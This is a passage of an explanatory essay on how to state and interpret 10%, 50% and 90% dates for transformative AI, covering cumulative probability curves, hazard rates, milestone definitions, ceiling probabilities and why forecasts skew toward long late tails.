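# How to state 10% and 90% dates for the arrival of transformative AI

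## What a 10% date and a 90% date mean

A forecast of transformative AI is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will change civilisation on a large scale. Nobody can name the year with much confidence, so many forecasters give a range. It runs from the 10% date, the year by which they think there is a 10% chance that the change will have happened, to the 90% date, the later year by which they think the chance is 90%. The range shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single year would not.

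The term "transformative AI" defines a technology by its effects on the world. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave some examples in Forethought's spring 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. AI would count if it could take over from humanity were it misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), if it had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or if it had doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen in different years, and none has a precise starting point. Ord compares this to hikers climbing through a cloud. They cannot say which step took them into it, but at some point they are clearly inside it and later clearly above it. The idea of being "inside the cloud" helps them plan the route from below, but becomes less useful as they get close. Other forecasters choose other thresholds, so a date means little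 unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

### The curve behind the dates

Suppose a forecaster writes down, for each coming year, the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of that year. The cumulative curve plots these probabilities against the years. It can rise or stay flat but never fall, since anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2036. If T is the year of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

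The 10% date is the year in which this curve reaches 10%, and the 90% date is the year in which it reaches 90%. The median, or 50% date, is the year in which it reaches 50%. The forecaster thinks arrival before that year is as likely as arrival after it (or never). The span from the 10% date to the 90% date is the 80% interval, because a tenth of the probability lies before it, in the early tail, and a tenth lies after it, in the late tail.

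The late tail includes the possibility that the event never happens, so a curve may level off before it reaches 90%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, held roughly such a view in 2021. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland recalls giving transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Someone with that curve has a 10% date and a median but no 90% date this century, so the honest answer for the 90% date is "none before 2100".

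The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability, where the curve climbs most steeply. People easily mistake it for the median, which can be years away. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027, and many readers took the year in the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Even so, according to the AI Futures Project, the Washington Post later compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's newer median, which made the forecast seem to have moved further than it had. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

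The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before, or F(t) − F(t−1) divided by 1 − F(t−1). The same calculation works for longer periods, such as the presidential terms in a forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord describes. Kokotajlo put 28% on arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after, and 24% on everything later. If AI has not arrived by January 2029, 72 of the original 100 points remain, and 35 of them belong to the next term, so the chance of arrival in that term is about 49%. If it has not arrived by the end of that term either, the chance for the following term is 13 out of the remaining 37, or about 35%. The raw shares fall by almost two thirds between those two terms (35% to 13%), while the hazard falls by less than a third. Much of the drop in the raw shares occurs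 because, on this forecast, AI would probably have arrived before the later term began.

### What each date commits a forecaster to

A forecaster who names 2029 as their 10% date thinks there is a one in ten chance that transformative AI will arrive by then. They consider this unlikely but would not be astonished if it happened. If they would be astonished, they should choose a later date. The 10% date is not the earliest date they think possible, since they put a tenth of the probability before it, and it is not a prediction that anything will happen in that year.

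Ord put this kind of claim in everyday words in an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July. Ord said that transformative AI could well arrive before the end of the current US administration but probably won't, and that Ord could not rule out its arrival even in the next nine months. That administration ends very close to Ord's own 10% date. "Could well" may be a little strong for a one-in-ten chance, and a listener might take it to mean 30%, which is a good reason to give the figure.

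If a forecaster's 90% date passes without transformative AI, they should be surprised, but only as surprised as they would be by anything with a one-in-ten chance. If they would be dumbfounded, their date is more like a 99% date. People often make such forecasts without giving a number. In November 2026 the newsletter writer TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, wrote that it would be "surprising to me but not shocking" if, with no effort to slow down, nothing close to an AI able to take over AI research had appeared by the end of 2028. That is about how surprised someone should be when their 90% date fails. But one reader might take the phrase to mean 75% and another 95%, and the wording doesn't settle which is right.

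When a 10% date passes without the event, the forecaster has nothing to explain, because that was the expected outcome. But according to Forethought's essay, although academics may hope that people will treat a named year as a median, most treat it as the point when they may start complaining that the event has not happened. Even if the forecaster's probabilities were perfect, a 10% date would draw these complaints nine times out of ten, and they would be misplaced.

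### How a single event can have a probability

All this assumes that "10%" has a meaning for an event that will happen once or not at all. We can't count how often transformative AI came before 2029 across many worlds, but there are two usual ways to give the number a meaning.

One way to check a 10% or 90% date is to treat it as the price of a bet. If a forecaster's 10% date is the end of 2029, they should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by then. They should be glad to buy the ticket at $5 or sell it at $20. If they would refuse to buy it even at $2, the date does not match their belief. For a 90% date, the same kind of ticket is worth $90. It is often easier to think about the reverse ticket, which pays $100 if transformative AI has *not* arrived by that date and is worth $10.

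A forecaster who refuses to bet on an arrival date is not necessarily insincere. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's posting of *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against early arrival, but granted that the offer would not work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after, because winnings paid after the event would be worth nothing to them. They would have to take the money now and repay it later if they were wrong, which, as the commenter pointed out, makes the bet a kind of loan, to be compared with what a bank would charge. The odds that someone accepts may therefore partly reflect a view about the future value of money.

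The same idea works without money. A forecaster can imagine an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones, and ask whether drawing a red ball at random is more or less likely than transformative AI arriving by 2029. If arrival seems more likely, the 10% date should be earlier than 2029, and if the red ball seems more likely, it should be later. The 10% date is the year for which the two seem equally likely. For the 90% date, the forecaster compares the chance of drawing a red ball with the chance that AI has still not arrived by a given year.

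The other way to give the number a meaning is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities across a forecaster's whole record match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten should happen. If they name 10% and 90% dates for twenty unrelated developments, about two should arrive before the 10% date, about sixteen should arrive between the two dates, and about two should not have arrived by the 90% date.

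Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster's track record has to come from other questions. Most of those will have closed within a few years, and a person who is good at one-year questions may not be equally good at forty-year ones. Whether AI arrives by a given date will also be evidence about the forecasters, but its strength depends on the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gave 10% to arrival by 2029 and another gave 1%. If AI does arrive by then, the first gave ten times as much probability to what happened, which is substantial evidence in that forecaster's favour. If it does not, the first gave 90% to what happened and the second gave 99%, a difference that should change hardly anyone's opinion of either forecaster.

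### Two forecasts read aloud

Ord's own forecast, made in spring 2026, is for AI that could seize control of the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038. The 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, which puts the 10% date at about 2029 and the 90% date at about 2126. Ord also gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, by 2031.

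Under this forecast, transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, when much of today's politics and technology would still be recognisable, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. There is also a 10% chance that it will not have arrived by 2126, when a child born in 2026 would turn 100. The chance that it falls outside the range from 2029 to 2126 is therefore 20%.

The early date is about 9 years from the median. The late date is almost 90.

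Ord also reports a forecast by Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon. It has the same lopsided form, so that form may not just reflect the caution of a forecaster who argues for broad ranges. Kokotajlo's forecast is for a different event, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which might come some time before the world changes in the way Ord has in mind. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The 10% date was 2027, three years before the median, and the 90% date was after 2050, more than twenty years after it. The shares for presidential terms imply a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, and the probability would take at least another thirteen years to reach 90%.

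Ord imagines a policymaker who finally understands that such a forecast means transformative AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside that range. Giving only "four years", the time until Kokotajlo's median, would have conveyed almost none of that.

These figures date from spring 2026, and Kokotajlo's have since moved earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that AI of this kind will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows its development. Ord's median was still 2038 in the July interview.

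The late side is also longer if we measure the distances as multiples instead of in years, as we might if we thought being wrong by a factor of two was equally easy in either direction. Counted from 2026, Ord's three dates are 3, 12 and 100 years ahead. The median is 4 times as far off as the early date, and the late date is more than 8 times as far off as the median. Kokotajlo's dates were about 1, 4 and more than 25 years ahead, so the factors are 4 and more than 6.

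Statisticians call a distribution of this shape right-skewed, and it is common in other people's forecasts too. Ord presents three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo and the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of the year in which AI could replace 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Their medians were very different, but the curves had the same form, stretched by different amounts. Even forecasters who disagree widely about the median seem to place the 10% date fairly near it and the 90% date far beyond it.

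## Fixing the event and the conditions

Before choosing a year, a forecaster has to write down what would have to happen for the forecast to come true, and what the forecast assumes. Two people who agree about everything that will happen in AI could still give 90% dates decades apart if one means the first system able to do most office work and the other means the year when most offices are empty. Both might call the event "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed definition beyond AI that can match people across a wide range of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement between forecasters, but that much of it remains when everyone uses the same definition.

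### Capability or effect on the world

An AI system may be able to do a job years before employers use it, and society may take longer still to change as a result. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat capability, deployment and social transformation as separate targets.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, forecasts AI's capability and its use separately. It gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. It then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between that arrival and AI actually doing half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. For comparison, the post estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

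Switching from capability to effect usually moves the late date more than the early one. If the capability came in 2027 and spread in three years, the effect would come in 2030, whereas if it came in 2034 and spread in ten years, the effect would come in 2044. AI that improves very quickly may help to speed up its own adoption, while in a slower world the delays add up. The years 2030 and 2044 are not the 25% and 50% dates for the effect, which also depend on how often early arrival goes together with fast spread.

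The size of the effect required by the definition also matters. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year, even if AI made rapid progress by 2030. Someone who shared the majority view and defined transformative AI by a surge in growth might see very capable AI arrive without the event having happened.

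### Every task, every occupation or most remote work

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked about two milestones that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

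Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL ought to come at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. The respondents put it much later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives these dates for the pooled curves:

| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
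| FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Difference | 20 years | 63 years | 733 years |

Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, which makes the gap 69 years. Their 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are only ten years apart.

The 2843 date comes from the pooled curve, which averages everyone's probabilities for each year. A minority of respondents gave answers that imply almost no chance of FAOL for centuries, and they hold the average down long after most of the others have reached near certainty, so 2843 should not be taken as a considered estimate. The individual answers show a smaller shift in the late date. Among respondents who were asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For FAOL they were 40, 70 and 100 years. The late date still moves further, by 50 years against 35 for the early date. Measured as a multiple, however, the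 early date moves more, since it becomes eight times as distant while the late date doubles. The rule that a stricter definition mainly moves the late date therefore holds here when the shift is measured in years, but how strongly it holds depends a good deal on the pooling.

Why the two milestones are so far apart is unknown, as Grace and colleagues admit. The gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. They offer several possible explanations:

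- If both questions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers without changing the subject.
- Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.
- Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. This may have left them thinking about the hardest cases.
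- Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

Sarma and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey's instruction to think about feasibility. Some respondents may have pictured real workplaces anyway, but we can't tell from the survey how many did.

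Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of one question and combines the answers. Combined this way, and with a different pooling method, the answers give a 20% date of 2048, a 50% date of 2073 and an 80% date of 2103. Having a single result prevents people from choosing whichever milestone's dates suit them. But if respondents had two events in mind, the combined dates describe neither. Selective reporting is a reasonable worry, though. Of 20 articles citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, seven reported at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both, so most readers of this literature will have seen only the earlier date.

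The word "every" also matters a lot in both definitions. The date for every occupation is the date for the last one, so a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay it by decades. A forecaster who asks about 90% of knowledge work drops the last tenth and doesn't have to wait for robots that can do a plumber's job. This should bring the 90% date forward a lot. It should bring the 10% date forward less, because if AI improves fast enough to reach the easier threshold by 2030, it may reach the harder one soon after.

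### Cost limits and who decides

An AI system might do a job perfectly well at a price that nobody would pay, so many definitions include a cost limit. A recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track views of AI's future. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. For Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a definition of AGI with two parts:

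- A commercially available system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (one better than 90% of their peers in 2025) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running the system costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and an AI system does the same work better for $100 an hour. The system would meet the panel's cost limit, which is $200 an hour in this case, but fail the HLMI test because it is not cheaper than the worker. It would also exceed the limit of $25 an hour in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forecast that multiplies the probabilities of several steps.

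A reader of that forecast objected that costs falling below $25 an hour and companies building enormous numbers of chips and power plants are strongly correlated, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. The same objection applies to any definition with several parts. Two requirements that each have a 50% chance will both hold with a 25% chance if they are unrelated, but with a 50% chance if they always occur together. A forecaster who adds a cost limit should therefore estimate how likely costs are to be low enough *in the worlds where the capability exists*.

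Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. In Wave 8, the event was that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI, as defined above, exists. This gives the question a judge, which vaguer forecasts lack, but it also means that forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion. The panel might recognise AGI a few years late or be stricter than the definition, and forecasters looking as far as 2100 have to imagine a panel whose members mostly haven't been born. The written definition is also inconsistent. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

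Having a panel judge the outcome can also change what a percentage means. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticised an earlier question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute later reworded its report, which now gives the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose a scenario. For one scenario, that share is 23%, which is not the same as a 23% probability. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose a scenario would put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero.

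When forecasters don't say who will judge whether the event has happened, readers have to decide for themselves. Part of the work in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was turning Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" into a claim that could be proved true or false.

### The chance that it happens at all

An event can be defined and still never happen. The ceiling probability is the chance that it ever happens, or that it happens by some far date. A cumulative curve like Lifland's in 2021 flattens out at this level.

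In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. The institute then asked when, *if* this happened before 2100, it would happen. The median expert's answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These probabilities are conditional, because they describe only the worlds in which AGI arrives this century. To get the unconditional probabilities, which cover every world, we multiply by 0.8:

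- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%
- by 2100, 0.8 × 100% = 80%

On these figures, the panel puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 below 50%, although a Forecasting Research Institute heading gave experts' median forecast as "by 2050". Superforecasters also gave a ceiling of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

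If c is the ceiling and G(t) is the conditional curve, the unconditional curve is F(t) = c × G(t). The date for a probability q is the year in which G reaches q/c. With a ceiling of 0.8, the unconditional 50% date is when G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens between 2050 and 2065 (around 2057 if the curve rises steadily). The 10% date is when G reaches 12.5%, some time before 2039. The 90% date would require G to reach 112.5%, which is impossible, so there is no 90% date before 2100. The remaining 20% covers both arrival in later centuries and "never", and the survey doesn't show how the experts would divide it.

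These calculations treat the panel as one person, which is only approximately right. Suppose three panellists give ceilings of 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional chances of arrival by 2050 are 50%, 30% and 90%. Multiplying the median ceiling of 80% by the median conditional chance of 50% gives 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances are 25%, 24% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. The proper method is to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median. Without the individual answers, we should read the 20%, 40% and 60% as rough figures. We can be more confident that there is no 90% date by 2100, since a median expert who gives 80% by 2100 cannot give 90% by an earlier year.

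### Wars, laws and deliberate slowdowns

Forecasts can be conditional on other things too. A forecaster may assume that no major war interrupts chip production, that governments don't restrict AI, or that companies don't agree to slow down. Forecasters often leave these assumptions unstated, sometimes because they have never decided whether to make them.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary material had implied that the authors were allowing for slowdowns, but the project said that they "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. This makes their older dates hard to compare with their newer ones, since a date might have changed because an author learned something about AI or only because the author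 began answering a different question.

A condition of this kind shortens the late tail because the worlds it removes are mostly late ones. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to a serious slowdown, and who has these cumulative curves in mind:

| By the end of | No slowdown | Slowdown | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 2029 | 22% | 6% | 17% |
| 2031 | 50% | 15% | 40% |
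| 2033 | 65% | 25% | 53% |
| 2040 | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| 2060 | 97% | 75% | 90% |

The last column is 0.7 times the first curve plus 0.3 times the second. If the forecaster assumes no slowdown, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2028, 2031 and 2040. If they allow for one, the dates are 2029, 2033 and about 2060. Allowing for a slowdown makes the 10% date one year later and the 90% date about twenty years later. The 10% date changes less because a slowdown has little time to matter before 2029, and transformative AI is unlikely to arrive by then even without one.

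A forecast that assumes no slowdowns can still have a long tail. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three assumed the fastest feasible progress, so their dates include no allowance for regulation. Their 10% dates fell between January and June 2027, but their 90% dates were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. They shared a definition, a condition and much of their evidence, yet their 90% dates spanned forty years.

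A forecaster can assume a condition without expecting it to hold. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their newer forecasts while urging the industry to pause. Anyone who wants a date for the actual world has to account for a possible slowdown, as in the table, using their own estimate of how likely it is.

The same arithmetic lets us test whether the instruction to assume no major disruption to science explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL. For this alone to account for the gap, dropping the assumption would have to move the 50% date for HLMI from 2047 to about 2110. The HLMI curve stands at 80% in 2110, and 62.5% of 80% is 50%, so respondents would need to see at least a 37.5% chance of a disruption serious enough to keep HLMI from arriving by then. Some AI researchers may be that pessimistic, but 37.5% seems high for a typical one,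 so the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

A conditional forecast can also mislead if we read it as a prediction of what a policy would do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example from elections, where people may ask what will happen to the economy if one party wins when they want to know what that party's victory would *cause*. Forecasts that assume no slowdown have the same problem. If governments step in only when AI progress alarms them, the worlds without a slowdown will include many in which progress was disappointing. A forecast for those worlds could be later than a forecast for a world in which alarming progress continued and nobody stepped in. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" largely avoids this problem because it fixes the pace of development directly.

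### A checklist for the forecast

A well-posed forecast states:

- the threshold, and whether AI must only be able to reach it or must already have changed the world
- which work counts (every task, every occupation or a given share of remote work)
- the highest cost at which a system still qualifies
- who decides that the event has happened, and on what evidence
- what the forecaster assumes about war, regulation and deliberate slowdown, and how likely those assumptions are to hold
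- the ceiling probability, the far date it refers to, and whether the 10%, 50% and 90% dates already allow for it
- the month in which the forecaster made it

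## Why the late tail is longer than the early one

Transformative AI cannot arrive in the past, and there is no final year by which it must arrive. If a forecaster's median is 12 years away, the 10% date can be at most 12 years earlier than the median. The 90% date can be 20 or 200 years later than the median, and it doesn't exist if the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives.

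The late tail can be longer than the early one, but it doesn't have to be. Someone could consistently give 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 6, 12 and 15 years from now, which put the longer gap before the median. But if someone has a median of 12 years and sees even a 10% chance of waiting more than 24, their late gap must be longer, because the early gap has to fit within the 12 years between now and the median. How much longer depends on how the chance of arrival changes from year to year.

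### The same chance every year

In the simplest model the hazard rate never changes. With a median of 12 years, the yearly chance r has to satisfy (1 − r)^12 = 0.5, which makes it about 5.6%. The 10% date comes when the chance of no arrival has dropped to 0.9, and the 90% date when it has dropped to 0.1:

- 10% date: 12 × log 0.9 / log 0.5 = 12 × 0.152 = 1.8 years
- 90% date: 12 × log 0.1 / log 0.5 = 12 × 3.32 = 39.9 years

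The early gap, from the 10% date to the median, is 10.2 years. The late gap, from the median to the 90% date, is 27.9 years, or 2.7 times as long. A different rate would lengthen or shorten the time to all three dates by the same factor, so the late gap would still be 2.7 times the early one.

The late dates are far apart because each year removes the same fraction of the remaining probability, so the amount removed shrinks every year. Half the probability is left after 12 years, a quarter after 24, and an eighth after 36. The first ten percentage points take 1.8 years to build up, while the ten between 80% and 90% take 12 years.

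### Being wrong by a factor

Some forecasters think of their error as a multiple. They might say that their median of 12 years is as likely to be four times too long as four times too short. If the 10% date is then 12 / 4 = 3 years away, the 90% date is 12 × 4 = 48 years away. The gaps on either side of the median are 9 and 36 years. In this model, the late gap is always the early gap multiplied by the factor the forecaster allows for error. A forecaster who allows a factor of two gets dates of 6, 12 and 24 years, with gaps of 6 and 12.

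Ord's forecast in Forethought's essay has the same first two dates, but its 90% date is 100 years away, about twice as far off as it would be under this model. A forecaster who gives a tail that long needs some further reason to expect that AI may take a very long time if it doesn't come fairly soon.

### A yearly chance that falls

One such reason would be a drop in the hazard rate. Take a 10% chance each year for five years and 3% a year after that. The 10% date is one year away. After five years the chance of no arrival is 0.9^5 = 0.59, and from then on each year multiplies it by 0.97:

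- median: 0.59 × 0.97^n = 0.5 gives n = 5.5, so the date is 10.5 years away
- 90% date: 0.59 × 0.97^n = 0.1 gives n = 58.3, so the date is about 63 years away

If the hazard had stayed at 10%, the median would have been 6.6 years away and the 90% date 22 years away. The decline in the hazard adds about four years to the median and more than forty to the 90% date, but does not change the 10% date.

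The size of the fall matters a great deal. These are the dates for a hazard of 10% over the first five years and various rates afterwards:

| Yearly chance after year five | 50% date (years away) | 90% date (years away) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 7% | 7.3 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 9.1 | 48.5 |
| 3% | 10.5 | 63.3 |
| 1% | 21.6 | 181.7 |

If two forecasters agree about the next five years but put the yearly chance after that at 7% and 3%, their medians can be about three years apart while their 90% dates are more than thirty years apart. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of transformative AI in the 2040s, which may be why people who seem to agree about AI can give such different 90% dates.

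### Why the chance might fall after about 2030

Forecasters who expect the yearly chance of arrival to fall usually point to the inputs to AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) estimates that the computing power available for AI is tripling every year. Companies use it to train larger models and run more experiments. If breakthroughs come from trying things at new scales, one is more likely in a year when computing power triples than in a year when it grows by half.

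Computing power will be hard to keep tripling for much longer. AI companies have gained chips partly by taking over production that used to serve phones and other devices. AI chips now use about half of the world's most advanced capacity, so that share can only double once more. Further growth requires new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and a single company, ASML, supplies those machines. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, working at full capacity, might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, a year.

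Electricity and the supply of researchers also limit how long AI can keep scaling quickly. Based on current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take at least 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry can't repeat such growth many times before it runs out of talented researchers. 80,000 Hours concludes that if AI able to contribute to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032, the yearly chance of its arrival will drop substantially.

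A slowdown in the growth of computing power can skew the dates even when the forecaster's uncertainty about AI itself isn't skewed. A forecaster might think transformative AI needs 10 times today's computing power (with 10% confidence that this is enough), 100 times (50%) or 1,000 times (90%). If computing power triples each year, every factor of ten takes 2.1 years, so the dates are evenly spaced at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 years away. If growth instead drops to a factor of 1.5 a year after the fourth year, the dates become 2.1, 4.5 and 10.2 years away. The gap between the 50% and 90% dates is then more than twice the gap between the 10% and 50% dates, because all the growth from 100 to 1,000 times happens at the slower rate.

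*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found the same pattern with a more careful model. It forecast AI's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Time horizon and computing power had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizon. With OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI that completes month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. The delay was seven years for the harder milestone of completing them 80% of the time.

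Their evidence for the link between computing power and time horizon is modest. They tested the link on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and don't consider the result decisive. They also assume that AI cannot speed up research without more computing power, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Construction times could delay transformative AI further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025 by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes two or three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want to see returns before spending more therefore have to wait longer at each step. By this estimate,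 a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time implied. Epoch AI also noted that builders can beat the usual times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

At the end of 2026, the slowdown is still mostly a prediction. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says that computing power was tripling each year as of July, and in *AI 2030*, Epoch AI expects exponential growth in computing power, investment and data to last until 2030. This is compatible with a slowdown in the 2030s, but it is evidence against one that has already started.

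The evidence seems strongest for chips. AI's share of chip production can't pass 100%, and Wiblin reports that even in the present boom the stock of chip-printing machines is growing only 20% a year. The evidence is weaker for money. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online post, argued that funding could not keep up the pace beyond about 2029, and predicted that repeating this decade's growth in training would take until about 2050. But the argument applied only if AI had not become a transformative commercial success by then. By October 2026 the leading companies were earning more than $100 billion a year, and 80,000 Hours thought revenue might reach trillions within one to three years on current trends. An industry that rich could pay two or three times the usual price for electricity and finance many more chip factories.

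80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in computing power slowed, progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if growth in research staff also slowed dramatically. If the yearly chance of arrival fell in proportion to progress, it would drop from 10% to between 4% and 7% in the first case and to between 3% and 4% in the second. The example with a fall to 3% is therefore near the severe end of these estimates, and a 90% date 30 to 50 years away would fit the milder case better. The proportional link is only a guess, though, because progress could slow by half and still cross the threshold the following year.

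### A chance of "never"

The late tail must also include any chance that transformative AI never arrives, perhaps because civilisation collapses first or because governments ban it permanently. If "never" gets 5% and the other 95% follows the constant hazard from before, with its 12-year half-life, the cumulative curve is F(t) = 0.95 × (1 − 0.5^(t/12)). The curve reaches 10% when the part in brackets equals 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105, which happens after 1.9 years instead of 1.8. It reaches 90% when that part equals 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947, which happens after 51 years instead of 39.9. The median rises from 12 years to 12.9.

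A 5% chance of "never" takes up half of the late tail and leaves five points for all late arrivals. With 8% on "never" the 90% date is 66 years away, and with 9% it is 78. At 10% the part in brackets would have to equal 1, which it never does, so there is no 90% date, just as the median LEAP expert had none before 2100. The 10% date is still only 2.0 years away in that case.

### Not knowing which chance is right

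"Never" means a hazard of zero. Most forecasters are also unsure how high the hazard is if it isn't zero, and this uncertainty lengthens the late tail even if the true hazard is constant.

A forecaster might think that AI is either easy, with a 10% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and find the two equally likely. The chance that it arrives in the first year is the average, 5.5%. The chance of 20 years passing without AI is 0.9^20 = 0.12 if the problem is easy and 0.99^20 = 0.82 if it is hard. After 20 such years, the forecaster should therefore lower the chance that the problem is easy from 50% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.82) = 13%, and the chance that AI arrives in the next year to 2.2%.

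In this example, the 10% date is 1.9 years away, the median is 17 and the 90% date is 160. A single constant hazard with the same median would put the 90% date at 58 years. Demographers have long known this effect from death rates, because the frailest people tend to die first and leave a hardier group behind. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that a population's overall hazard declines when its members have different constant hazards.

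Several open questions about AI could split forecasts in this way. In July 2026 Wiblin listed four that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

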